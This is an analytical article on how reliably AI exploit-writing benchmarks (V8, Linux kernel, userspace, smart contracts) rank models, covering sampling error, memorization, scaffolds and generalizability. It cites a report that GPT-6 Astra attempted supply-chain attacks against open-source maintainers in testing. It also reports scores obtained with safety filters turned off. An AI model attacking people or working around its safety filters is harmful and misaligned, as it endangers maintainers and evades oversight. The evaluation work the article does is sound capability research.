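A score based on 41 bugs is quite uncertain, because a different set of bugs could have given a different score. The standard error of a proportion p, measured on n independent bugs, is approximately √(p(1 − p)/n). For 18 out of 41, p is 0.44 and the standard error is 0.078. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from roughly 29% to 59%.

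This interval estimates how much Mythos Preview's best-of-three score might have differed on another 41 V8 bugs of the same kind, with the same agent, 300 turns, information and defences. It doesn't estimate how much the score would differ on other programs.

Cheng and colleagues say the 41 bugs came from a public list called the V8 Exploit Tracker. The name suggests that people tend to add a flaw to the list once somebody has exploited it. If so, the 41 are easier to exploit than a random selection of V8 flaws. A statistical interval doesn't correct for that, because it only describes other bugs that could have come from the same list.

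The formula also assumes that the bugs are independent, but several WebAssembly type confusions that an attacker can exploit in much the same way would not be. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the bugs come in families of five, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.3. The variance is then larger by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 41 bugs give about as much information as 19 independent ones, and the interval widens to plus or minus 23 points.

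### One sandbox and 41 failures

The public models' zeros are harder to interpret. If a model fails on 41 independent bugs, an analyst can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 7%. But these failures had a common cause. A model that could do everything an exploit needs except get out of V8's sandbox would fail on all 41 bugs, and on another 400 for the same reason. The extra tests would mostly confirm that it can't get past this particular defence.

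This doesn't matter much for a claim about V8, because real V8 attacks also have to get past the sandbox, and a model that never escapes it isn't much use for taking over V8. For a claim about software in general, the 41 failures amount to roughly one observation, because the benchmark contains only one defence of this type. The same model might do well against a program with no comparable defence, because GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all gained some control over memory on a fair number of bugs before the sandbox stopped them.

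A shared obstacle also makes scores jump, because a model that learns a dependable way past the sandbox can improve on many bugs at once. A long run of zeros can therefore end with little warning. When Lee and Brumley released their results in May 2026, public models had essentially no complete exploits. Less than four months later, on September 3, OpenAI published a perfect score for Astra, which it achieved even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

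The original 41 bugs could still separate weaker models after that. In OpenAI's comparison, Claude Opus 5 scored 70%, several points below GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Newer bugs in the same program

Astra scored 61 points lower on the 20 newer V8 bugs that OpenAI collected than on the original set. That drop may not be an accurate measure of how much memorization had raised the original score.

But the two tests differ in more than the age of the bugs, according to OpenAI's system card and the footnotes to its launch announcement:

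| | Original set | June–August 2026 set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bugs | 41 | 20 |
| Target | V8 on its own | V8 and official Chrome releases for Linux |
| What earns credit | partial credit by stage, full credit for code execution | code execution through the specified bug |
| Attempts | pooled over five | probably averaged |
| Turn limit | not stated | 300 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

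A large part of Sol's fall could come from a change in what the score counts, because the original set gives partial credit for capabilities inside the sandbox and the newer set doesn't. A model that gained all of those capabilities on every bug but never escaped the sandbox would collect 9 of the 16 capabilities, scoring 56% on the original set and zero on the newer one. Partial credit can't explain Astra's 100%, since full marks require code execution on every bug.

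How OpenAI combined the attempts matters more for Astra. OpenAI doesn't say how it did this on the newer set, but Astra's 39.0% can't be a simple count of bugs solved, because 39.0% of 20 bugs is 7.8. The other two scores OpenAI gives for this set are 5.5% for Sol and 11.5% for Sol when it ran into fewer limits. All three scores are multiples of 0.5%, which is consistent with averaging 200 results, such as ten for each bug.

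If 39.0% is an average over attempts, Astra's best-of-five score on the newer bugs could have been anywhere from 39% to about 92%. It would be 39% if Astra always succeeded on some bugs and never on the others, and about 92% (1 − 0.61⁵) if it had a 39% chance on every bug in each attempt. Under matching scoring rules, the fall could therefore have been anywhere from about 8 to 61 points.

The turn limits may also differ. OpenAI calls Sol's 5.5% an artifact of the 300-turn limit, and Sol's score roughly doubled when the limits constrained it less. No corresponding figure is available for Astra. With only 20 bugs, the confidence interval around 39% could be as wide as plus or minus 21 points.

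### Why the scores fell

Memorization could plausibly explain whatever part of the fall is real. The original bugs go back as far as 2023, and people have published explanations and exploits for many V8 flaws of that age. In the transcripts, Lee and Brumley saw models reusing general approaches as a human researcher would, but they don't claim to have ruled out memorization in every case.

The grader changes the memory layout, but a model can still reproduce a memorized exploit that works out the addresses as it runs. The changes also don't establish which flaw the exploit used. This second problem may matter more, because an old version of V8 contains other flaws that became public later. A model that recalls one of them can use it on every task whose version of V8 still has it, whatever bug the task assigns. Astra did this at least once. The newer set largely prevents this because it requires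 the specified bug and because recent Chrome releases have fewer flaws with published exploits.

Training on V8 as a target would have a different effect. A developer could give a model thousands of practice attempts at V8 exploitation without including any of the test bugs. The model would learn how V8 lays out memory and how its sandbox works, which would help with both new and old V8 bugs. This training would raise both scores, so it can't explain a fall from one to the other, and neither test can detect it. But it could make both scores a poor guide to performance on other programs. Lee and Brumley designed ExploitBench so that the same setup works for training and testing, and the code and containers are public, so this kind of training is easy.

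The newer bugs may also be harder. They come from 13 recent stable releases of Chrome, and V8's defences have probably improved since some of the older versions in the original set. OpenAI warns that some of the 20 may not allow code execution under the test conditions. If only 12 did, Astra's 39% would be 65% of the highest possible score. The original bugs, by contrast, came from a list of exploits, and Astra's perfect score shows that code execution was possible in all of those V8 versions.

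During the newer test, Astra found two zero-days in the software and used them in its exploits. No public exploit existed for it to remember, which counts against memory as the main source of its skill. Most likely all three factors contributed: old exploits helped on the original set, the newer set was harder, and the change in scoring exaggerated the difference. The published figures don't show how much each factor mattered.

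A cleaner comparison would score both sets by the same rule, allow the same number of attempts and turns, and include a model whose training data ends before any of the bugs became public. If that model scored about the same on both sets, memorization would look like the main reason Astra scored lower on the newer one. If it also did much worse on the newer set, difficulty would look like the main reason. Until somebody runs that comparison, 39% is the better guide to how often Astra exploits a new V8 bug in one attempt, and 100% is better understood as a sign that the old set can no longer measure improvement.

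### Other tests on one program

*HonestCyberEval* (Ristea, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2025) is a single-target benchmark that predates ExploitBench. It uses the web server nginx, with flaws planted for a US government competition. Agents had to find an input that triggered the planted flaw, and the best model, OpenAI's o1, succeeded for about 93% of the flaws. Triggering a flaw is only the second stage on the V8 scale, so models could come close to the maximum score while still a long way from taking over hardened software. People also chose where to plant the flaws, which creates a sampling problem that V8's real bugs avoid.

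By contrast, security researcher Sean Heelan used a single flaw. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026), he describes giving agents a zero-day in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine, and varying the mitigations and the attacker's goal across six scenarios. The agents wrote more than 40 different exploits. GPT-5.2 solved every scenario and Claude Opus 4.5 solved all but two. These results are useful evidence of how the models handle different defences, but the exploits count as only one example for judging performance on other bugs, since they all start from the same flaw. Heelan also notes that QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the engines in Chrome and Firefox, and says nobody can be sure the result carries over to those engines until someone tests it on them.

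Anthropic's tests on Firefox used SpiderMonkey, a JavaScript engine roughly comparable to V8, running on its own without the rest of the browser's defences. According to Anthropic's post on Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) reports that the attempts started from 50 groups of crashes, but almost every success relied on the same two bugs. Mythos was evidently good at spotting which flaws were worth pursuing, a valuable skill for an attacker, but a confidence interval that treated the successes as independent would be far too narrow, much as it would be for 41 failures at one sandbox.

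Cheng and colleagues say the Firefox and V8 results are similar in that models before Opus 4.6 could trigger flaws but made no progress towards exploits, and Mythos was far ahead of the rest. This is some evidence that skill carries over between two JavaScript engines. The engines do similar jobs and have many of the same types of flaw, so a web server or an operating system would be a much harder test of whether the ranking holds.

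## Measuring how much scores change across targets

ExploitGym tests the same models on tasks from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Wang and colleagues published the number of successes for seven models in each area, which is enough data for a small, rough G-study. The models rank in much the same order in all three areas, except that the two strongest swap places on the kernel.

### What ExploitGym tests

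Wang and colleagues divide their 898 tasks into three domains:

- Userspace has 520 tasks from 161 projects, mostly written in C or C++, such as the video tool FFmpeg. "Userspace" means ordinary programs that run outside the core of the operating system.
- V8 has 185 tasks.
- The Linux kernel has 193 tasks. The agent starts as a restricted process and has to gain the kernel's own privileges.

For each ExploitGym task, the agent gets the source code, a running copy of the target, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. By default it doesn't get the patch, whereas ExploitBench provides the patch but not the triggering input. Because an ExploitGym agent already has that input, it starts from the second of the five stages and has to turn a known crash into code execution. It gets one two-hour attempt, and the main results come from runs with the mitigations off.

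The three domains also differ in where the bugs came from. The userspace tasks come mainly from CyberGym, which Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) describes as a collection of 1,507 past flaws in 188 projects. Automated testing tools found most of the userspace bugs by feeding programs unusual inputs until the programs failed. The V8 tasks include both bugs found this way and bugs reported by people. Some of the kernel tasks come from a Google competition in which people submit working exploits, so those flaws are known to be exploitable.

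Many of the benchmark's tasks may be impossible. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the benchmark creators' estimate that 60–70% of the tasks allow code execution with the mitigations off. Impossible tasks lower every model's score and shrink the gaps between models, but they can't put a weaker model ahead of a stronger one.

### Successes by model and domain

These are the numbers of tasks each model solved through the assigned flaw, with the success rate in brackets:

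| Model | Userspace (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Mean of the three rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 (20.6%) | 38 (20.5%) | 12 (6.2%) | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 (13.7%) | 27 (14.6%) | 22 (11.4%) | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 (7.3%) | 15 (8.1%) | 1 (0.5%) | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 (2.3%) | 2 (1.1%) | 1 (0.5%) | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 (1.9%) | 2 (1.1%) | 0 | 1.0% |
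| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 (0.8%) | 3 (1.6%) | 0 | 0.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 (0.8%) | 0 | 0 | 0.3% |
| Mean of the seven models | 6.8% | 6.7% | 2.7% | 5.4% |

Mythos Preview leads on userspace and V8, but GPT-5.5 solved almost twice as many kernel tasks. The overall totals, 157 for Mythos and 120 for GPT-5.5, don't show this because 58% of the tasks are in userspace.

Wang and colleagues give several reasons why kernel exploitation is different. All running processes share the kernel's memory, so its layout is hard to predict. Many kernel flaws are race conditions whose timing the attacker only partly controls. A small change in version or settings can require a new approach, and a crash leaves little information to learn from. One model could plausibly be better than another at handling these problems but worse at exploiting ordinary programs.

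### Working out the variance components

The domains have different numbers of tasks, so the analysis uses percentages rather than counts. A two-way analysis of variance splits each percentage into the overall mean, an effect for the model, an effect for the domain, and a residual.

Mythos's mean is 10.4 points above the overall mean of 5.4%, and the kernel's mean is 2.7 points below it. If the two effects simply added up, Mythos would score about 13.1% on the kernel. It scored 6.2%, which is 6.8 points below that prediction. GPT-5.5 scored 0.9 points above its own prediction on the kernel.

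The calculation then has three steps, with variances in squared percentage points:

1. Take the variance of the seven model means, which is 42.1, and multiply it by the three domains. This gives the mean square for models, 126.3.
2. Square the 21 leftovers and add them up, which gives about 105. Divide by 12, the number of leftovers that are free to vary once the means are known ((7 − 1) × (3 − 1)). This gives 8.8, the estimate for the model-by-domain interaction plus error.
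3. The model means differ partly because the leftovers don't cancel completely over three domains. Subtract that part and divide by the number of domains:

σ²_M = (126.3 − 8.8) / 3 ≈ 39

For a test with a single domain, the generalizability coefficient is

Eρ² = 39.2 / (39.2 + 8.8) ≈ 0.82

This is fairly high. A tester who could test on only one of the three domains would usually rank the seven models in roughly the right order. Absolute scores generalize slightly less well, because the domains also differ in difficulty. These differences add a variance of 4.3, which lowers the index of dependability, Φ, to 0.75.

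Part of the 8.8 comes from chance, both in which bugs the benchmark included and in how each attempt went. This part is 1.8 on average by the standard formula for a proportion, which is probably too high because all the models faced the same bugs. So at least 7 of the 8.8 seems to come from the interaction. An unlimited supply of tasks from one domain would raise the coefficient from 0.82 to about 0.85 at best.

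Most of the interaction involves the kernel. Across the seven models, V8 rates correlate at 0.99 with userspace rates, while kernel rates correlate at about 0.8 with either. So V8 scores predicted these models' relative success very well on userspace programs with the defences off, and less well on the kernel.

### Why close rivals are harder to rank

The coefficient of 0.82 depends on which models are in the comparison. Four of the seven scored below 3% in every domain, and most of σ²_M is the distance between them and the leaders. Here is the same calculation with the weaker models left out:

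| Models compared | σ²_M | Interaction plus error | One-domain coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All seven | 39.2 | 8.8 | 0.82 |
| Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 | 25.9 | 11.5 | 0.69 |
| Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 | below zero | 22.6 | 0 |

A true variance can't be negative, but an estimate of it can be when the leftover variation is large compared with the differences between the means. Analysts usually set a negative estimate to zero. For Mythos and GPT-5.5, the zero means that the gap between their scores varies so much across these domains that the data give no sign of a general difference. It doesn't establish that the two are equally capable.

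With an interaction of this size, one target can separate strong models from weak ones but can misrank models with similar average scores. The interaction variance is 8.8, so the gap between two models typically shifts by about √(2 × 8.8), or 4.2 points, from one domain to another. Mythos leads Opus 4.7 by 15 points on average, so a 4-point shift would not change their order. It leads GPT-5.5 by only 2.6 points, and if the shifts are normally distributed, that lead would reverse in about a quarter of domains.

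On the benchmark's own mix of tasks, though, Mythos's lead is convincing. Of the 898 tasks, both models solved 91, Mythos alone solved 66, and GPT-5.5 alone solved 29. The 66-to-29 split is 3.8 standard errors from the even split expected if the models were equally good on this mix. Mythos would therefore very likely score higher again on another 898 tasks chosen in the same way.

Mythos's lead depends on how many of the benchmark's tasks come from each domain. If each domain had equal weight, the lead would shrink from 4.1 points to 2.6. If kernel tasks made up more than about 56% of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 would be ahead. Two buyers could therefore read the same results and reasonably choose different models if one works on Linux and the other on video software.

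Wang and colleagues suggest that the two models solve different tasks because they use different strategies. Some of the difference must be luck, since each model had only one attempt per task and might have solved a different set on a second attempt. Repeated attempts would show how much of the difference is due to luck.

### How precise these estimates are

The coefficient of 0.82 is imprecise because it is based on only seven models and three domains. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of 0.49 to 0.96. For the top three models, the interval is 0 to 0.99, which rules out almost nothing. These intervals are approximate because the formula assumes normally distributed scores, and four of the seven models score near zero.

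The kernel reversal is also uncertain. GPT-5.5 leads there by 5.2 points, with a standard error of 2.9 in an unpaired test. That is a lead of 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual 1.96 threshold for statistical significance. A paired test would use only the kernel tasks that only one of the two models solved, and could be more precise.

The evidence that the gap between Mythos and GPT-5.5 changes across targets is stronger than the evidence that it reverses. Mythos is 6.9 points ahead on userspace and 5.2 behind on the kernel, a change of 12.1 points, or 3.3 standard errors. This evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks because the kernel result prompted the comparison. But even if the two models were level on the kernel, the userspace scores would have overstated Mythos's advantage there.

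Wang and colleagues chose the three domains for their importance, so the domains aren't a random sample of software. They acknowledge that the benchmark leaves out Windows, iOS and Android. Two of the domains, V8 and Linux, are single programs, while the userspace score is an average over 161 projects with about three tasks each. Averaging hides any project on which a model does unusually well or badly, so the variation between single programs is probably larger than 8.8.

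Each model also ran in only one scaffold, such as Mythos in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI, so each row of the table describes a model and its scaffold together. Some of a model's apparent strength on the kernel could come from its scaffold. The instructions may have differed too. Wang and colleagues say Mythos had an additional instruction file, whereas Cheng and colleagues say every model had identical prompts.

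The size of Mythos's lead over GPT-5.5 depends on the scoring rule. Agents often took over the target through a flaw other than the assigned one, and those attempts don't count as successes. If they did, Mythos would have 226 successes and GPT-5.5 would have 210, which would reduce Mythos's lead from 37 tasks to 16.

AI judges decided which attempts used the assigned flaw. On 58 attempts that experts checked, the GPT-5.5 judge's verdicts all matched the experts', while the Claude judge wrongly accepted two exploits of unrelated flaws. Only the Claude judge scored Mythos. If it wrongly accepted such exploits at the same rate there, Mythos's total would be about five too high.

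The coefficient also depends on the choice of scale. For the top three models, it falls from 0.69 to about 0.54 on the log-odds scale. Much of that drop comes from GPT-5.4, which solved only one kernel task, because one success more or less changes the log-odds a lot when the success rate is near zero.

### Results with the mitigations on

Wang and colleagues then repeated the tasks each model had solved, this time with the defences on. For userspace programs, these were memory randomization and a guard value that detects some kinds of overwriting. For V8, they were memory randomization and the heap sandbox. For the kernel, they were memory randomization and limits on which parts of the kernel an ordinary process can reach. Only three models still had any successes:

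| Model | Userspace | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |

The two leaders are further apart here than before, and which one is ahead depends on the target. Mythos has 17 successes to GPT-5.5's 3 on V8, but 3 to GPT-5.5's 8 on the kernel. A team that tested only V8 with its defences on would conclude that Mythos was nearly six times as good as GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, or less than half as good if it tested only the kernel. The V8 difference is about 3.3 standard errors if every task that wasn't repeated counts as a failure. The kernel difference is only about 1.5 standard errors.

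The reruns with the defences on covered only the tasks that a model had solved with them off, so these numbers aren't success rates on the full benchmark. A model might have solved some of the other tasks on a second attempt, even with the defences on, so the true counts could be higher. Mythos also had more second attempts than GPT-5.5 (157 versus 120).

Rerunning only the successes also makes the defences look more effective than they are, because some of the original successes were lucky and would have failed on a second attempt with nothing changed. If 70% of Mythos's successes were repeatable, for example, its total would have fallen from 157 to about 110 with the defences off, and only the further drop to 45 would be due to the defences. To measure their effect properly, testers would also need to repeat the same tasks with the defences off.

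### From hard targets to easier ones

Writing for Bugcrowd, Brumley argued that V8 is a hard target, so models that make progress on it can probably fully exploit less hardened software. ExploitGym tests several of the same models on ordinary programs, so we can use it to check this argument.

The argument holds in its weakest form. With the defences off, no model did better on the kernel than on userspace, and every model that exploited V8 or the kernel also exploited some ordinary programs. Every public model in both ExploitBench and ExploitGym produced at least a few complete userspace exploits, as Brumley predicted.

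Progress on V8 was a poor guide to how many userspace tasks a model could exploit. In ExploitBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 gained some control inside the V8 sandbox on a similar number of bugs (16, 13 and 12). In ExploitGym, they exploited 10, 71 and 4 of the 520 userspace tasks. With the ordinary defences on, the figures were 0, 10 and 0. The description "capable of full exploitation on less hardened software" therefore fits GPT-5.5 but is generous to the other two. Gemini and Opus 4.7 often gave up early, which may account for some of the gap.

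The argument also doesn't hold for rankings. GPT-5.5 was the best model on the kernel, the hardest domain on average, but was clearly behind Mythos on the two easier domains. Choosing a model by its kernel results would therefore have meant picking the wrong leader for ordinary programs.

A claim about "easier targets" needs to specify the bugs as well as the software, because a weak flaw in a poorly defended program can be harder to exploit than a strong flaw in a well-defended one. With the defences on, Mythos exploited at least 9% of the V8 tasks and, counting only the tasks it repeated, 5% of the userspace ones, even though V8 is surely better defended than most of the 161 userspace projects. The likely explanation is that many of the userspace bugs are hard to exploit, since automated tools find plenty of crashes that can't be turned into exploits.

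### Whether cyber benchmarks measure one skill

Another argument for generalizing is that scores on different cyber benchmarks tend to agree. If one skill drives all of them, a V8 score measures that skill, and the choice of target matters little. Epoch AI combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. They range from hacking puzzles to simulated company networks, though most test exploitation. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead.

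In the ExploitGym results, a single factor accounts for about 91% of the variation in the seven models' rates across the three domains, with each domain weighted equally. Yet the same data can't show which of the top two models is generally better. Both can be true because the seven models span a wide range of ability. Among children aged 4 to 14, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated because both grow with age, but shoe size is little help in picking out the best reader in a class of ten-year-olds. Likewise, newer and larger models tend to improve at everything, so benchmarks will rank models from several generations similarly even if they measure different skills.

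An index like this is therefore better for tracking progress over time than for comparing competing models. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos is much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but its 90% intervals for the two models overlap, at 3–13 months ahead of trend for Mythos and 1–5 months for GPT-5.5. The index also includes ExploitGym as one overall score, so GPT-5.5's lead on the kernel has no separate effect on the index.

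Epoch AI distinguishes exploiting flaws from finding them, and considers Mythos a clear advance only in exploitation. In curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, Mythos found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools.

A comparison of two OpenAI models from successive generations shows which part of the one-skill idea holds up. Most of these scores appear in a table from Penligent, a security vendor, and Irregular supplies the figures for FrontierCyber, its own test on real systems:

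| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench, original V8 flaws | 100% | 78.5% | 1.3 |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 30.3% | 1.4 |
| FrontierCyber | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 | 2.5 |
| Newer V8 flaws | 39.0% | 11.5% | 3.4 |

Astra scores higher in every comparison, so any one of these results could have been used to guess the order on the others. The size of its improvement varies, but the smallest and largest ratios both come from V8, so the choice of software can't be the only reason for the spread. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* warns that OpenAI's cyber results come from different scoring rules and environments and aren't interchangeable. A baseline score near 100%, for instance, leaves little room for a large ratio.

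### Smart contracts and a second JavaScript engine

V8, Linux and the userspace projects have a lot in common, since most of the flaws involve memory. Smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and control money, differ more because an attacker usually profits from a mistake in their logic. In SCONE-bench, which Anthropic developed with outside partners, a model has to find a flaw in a contract and steal the funds in a simulation.

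Cheng and colleagues ran an updated version with 12 contracts whose real exploits became public after the start of 2026, and after the knowledge cutoffs of the models they tested. Each model had eight attempts per contract. Mythos Preview exploited all 12, taking a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next model. This is evidence that its skill extends beyond memory flaws.

This test can't inform the comparison between Mythos and GPT-5.5, because it included only Anthropic models. Twelve contracts is also a very small sample, so a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of exploiting all of them. The dollar totals depend heavily on which contracts held the most money, so the ratio of two models' revenues doesn't measure how much more skilled one is than the other.

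The order of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 may also change between targets. Opus 4.7 was the only model besides Mythos to exploit one of the contracts, but it solved fewer ExploitGym tasks than the older Opus 4.6. This evidence is suggestive at most, because it rests on one contract and a model that tended to stop early.

Separate SEC-bench Pro results for V8 and SpiderMonkey would show how much scores change between two JavaScript engines. The Executive Brief's *OpenAI upgrades GPT-5.5-Cyber, boosts exploit success, and launches Patch the Planet* gives only total scores, which are 69.8% for GPT-5.5-Cyber (a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI specialized for security work) and 63.1% for GPT-5.5 itself.

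The specialized model scored 39.5% overall on ExploitGym, and the ordinary one scored 25.95%. On the log-odds scale, this advantage is about twice as large as the specialized model's advantage on SEC-bench Pro, which tests bug hunting. The extra training seems to have helped more with exploiting known flaws than with finding new ones.

OpenAI's ExploitGym figures shouldn't go into the G-study above. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 solved 120 of 898 tasks (13.4%). OpenAI's figure for the same model is almost twice that, so the test conditions or the set of tasks must have differed.

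### OpenAI's Linux run

The largest recent result on a single target is for the Linux kernel. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated system that searches for flaws, confirms them, tests whether they are exploitable and writes patches. In one run, which cost $1.2 million, the system wrote patches for 948 flaws that would let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine, at about $1,270 per flaw.

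According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber, a security version of Astra, produced the 948 exploits. That is 5.7 times the 166 that GPT-5.6 Sol produced in the same system. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, 1.6 times Sol's 30.3%.

The two tests measure different amounts of work. In the Linux run, the model had to find and reproduce each flaw before exploiting it, and improvements at successive stages multiply. This result could therefore reflect the extra stages rather than a large model-by-target interaction, with GPT-6 Cyber especially good at Linux.

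The published numbers fit that explanation. GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and exploited 948 of them, or 55%, which is close to its ExploitGym score. If Sol also exploited flaws at about its ExploitGym rate of 30%, its 166 exploits would have come from about 550 reproduced flaws. GPT-6 Cyber would then have reproduced about 3.1 times as many flaws and exploited them at 1.8 times the rate, which would account for the full 5.7-fold difference in exploits with hardly any Linux-specific ability.

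The ExploitGym score may also understate the improvement. If only about 65% of the tasks are possible, as the benchmark's creators estimate, GPT-6 Cyber solved about three quarters of the possible tasks and Sol just under half. The models are not close to any such limit on the Linux count.

It would help to decide between these explanations if we knew how many flaws Sol reproduced in the Linux run and how both models did on ExploitGym's kernel tasks alone. If GPT-6 Cyber's advantage is much larger on the kernel tasks than on userspace and V8, it is particularly strong on Linux. If the advantage is about the same in all three domains, most of the 5.7 comes from the longer chain of work.

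## Separating the model from its scaffold and budget

GPT-5.5 exploited 120 ExploitGym tasks with OpenAI's safety filters off. When Wang and colleagues turned the filters back on and used default prompts, the same model exploited none, and the filters usually stopped the agent before its first tool call. Every score in the last two sections also comes from a model working through a particular scaffold, with a particular limit on time or turns.

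### When the scaffold belongs in the score

Both of GPT-5.5's results are correct, but they support different claims. The result of zero is relevant to what an ordinary customer could have done with the model, because it counts the filters as part of the system. The result of 120 is more relevant to the risk from stolen model weights, though that risk also depends on how the model would perform in scaffolds other than Codex CLI.

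In the score model, the change of claim moves two terms. If the object of measurement is the whole system, the scaffold's general quality (S) and its fit with the model (MS) are both signal. For systems tested on one target, the coefficient becomes

Eρ² = (σ²_M + σ²_S + σ²_MS) / (σ²_M + σ²_S + σ²_MS + σ²_rest/n_v)

where σ²_rest collects everything that varies from bug to bug. With enough bugs this approaches 1. If the object is the model alone, σ²_MS goes back to being error.

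Most benchmarks use one scaffold per model, and there are two ways to choose it:

- Every model uses the same scaffold. S is then equal for all of them, and each model's average differs from the others by M + MS.
- Every model uses its own maker's tool. The averages then differ by M + S + MS, so a good tool can make its model look good.

ExploitBench's main results use a common scaffold, and Lee and Brumley write that any differences in those results are directly attributable to the model. A common scaffold does rule out the scaffold's overall effect (S) as a cause, but not the interaction between model and scaffold (MS). A plain scaffold may suit one model better than another, and testers who use only one scaffold can't detect this, just as they can't detect V8-specific skill with only one target.

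Averaging over scaffolds is also the wrong summary for some claims, because an attacker would use whichever scaffold worked best and could switch models too. Across all models and time limits, Wang and colleagues' runs together exploited 239 of the tasks, while the best single configuration exploited 157.

### ExploitBench with coaching and with Codex

Lee and Brumley ran their benchmark in up to three ways. The first was the plain scaffold behind the results in the earlier section on V8. The second added coaching, because early tests had shown some models stopping before they had either succeeded or run out of turns. The coach sent three kinds of message:

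- After 50 turns without a submission, it asked the model to submit whatever it had.
- At 75% of the turn limit, it told the model to consolidate its best result rather than start something new.
- If the model stopped early, it asked it to continue.

The third way, which they used only for GPT-5.5, replaced their scaffold with Codex CLI. These are the numbers of bugs, out of 41, on which each model reached a stage in at least one of three runs, first without coaching and then with it:

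| Model | Control inside the sandbox | Control outside it | Code execution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | 35 → 37 | 21 → 27 | 18 → 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 → 22 | 2 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 → 8 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 → 12 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 → 9 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Among the public models, Gemini went from first to fourth at the inside-the-sandbox stage, and GPT-5.5 went from second to first. The other four hardly changed.

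Gemini's fall under coaching was probably due in part to failed connections to Google's servers. Its coached runs had about three times as many of these failures, which ended runs early. The number of bugs on which Gemini reached the faulty code also fell, from 40 to 29. Reaching that code takes little more than reading the patch, so interrupted runs explain this drop better than bad advice does.

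GPT-5.5's gain is more convincing because Codex produced nearly the same result. With Codex, the model achieved control inside the sandbox on 20 bugs, compared with 13 in the plain scaffold. Some of the coached gain may come from the reminders to submit, since a model gets no credit for a capability it builds but never submits to the grader.

For Mythos, a difference of two bugs could easily be due to chance. A model that exploits a bug in one run out of three on average will fail all three runs about 30% of the time. With coaching, Mythos got out of the sandbox on six more bugs but finished fewer exploits. The message to consolidate may have encouraged it to settle for partial credit, though chance could also explain this.

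We can put a number on how well the ranking survives coaching. Treat the plain and coached scaffolds as two conditions, keep the 41 bugs fixed, and use the counts for control inside the sandbox. The same analysis of variance as for ExploitGym's domains gives:

| Models compared | σ²_M | Interaction plus error | One-scaffold coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All nine | 128 | 9.8 | 0.93 |
| The eight public models | 39 | 11 | 0.78 |
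| Gemini, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 | below zero | 24 | 0 |

As with targets, testing with one scaffold is enough to separate strong models from weak ones but not to rank models of similar strength. Excluding Gemini from the last row because of its server failures raises the coefficient to about 0.38, which is still low and is based on only three models. Some of the interaction is also random variation between runs, which would show up if Lee and Brumley repeated the plain runs.

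With Codex, GPT-5.5 also achieved code execution on one bug, at an average cost of $10 a run instead of $51. In one run without Codex, GPT-5.5 had already gained every capability except code execution on the same bug. Lee and Brumley therefore describe the benefit of Codex as small, and it is small compared with Mythos's 18 bugs. But GPT-5.5 reached the inside-the-sandbox stage on seven more bugs with Codex than without it, a larger difference than the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini. The comparison would be better evidence about scaffolds in general if other models had also run in their makers' tools.

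### Scaffolds tied to models in ExploitGym

Wang and colleagues ran each model in the tool its maker recommends. The Claude models ran in Claude Code, the GPT models in Codex CLI and Gemini in Gemini CLI. GLM-5.1 also ran in Claude Code, as its maker Z.ai recommends, and was the only model that ran in another company's tool.

Comparisons between models run in the same tool are fairly safe. In the same version of Claude Code, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, Opus 4.6 solved 15, Opus 4.7 solved 7 and GLM-5.1 solved 4. The tool can't be the main reason for Mythos Preview's score, because the other three models did so badly with it. Likewise, GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks in Codex and GPT-5.4 solved 54.

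Comparisons between models run in different tools are harder to interpret. Mythos ran in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, so Mythos's 37-task lead reflects differences between the tools and how well each suits its model, as well as differences between the models. Mythos may also have had adjusted instructions, though accounts conflict. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that using the same instructions for every model can accidentally favour one of them.

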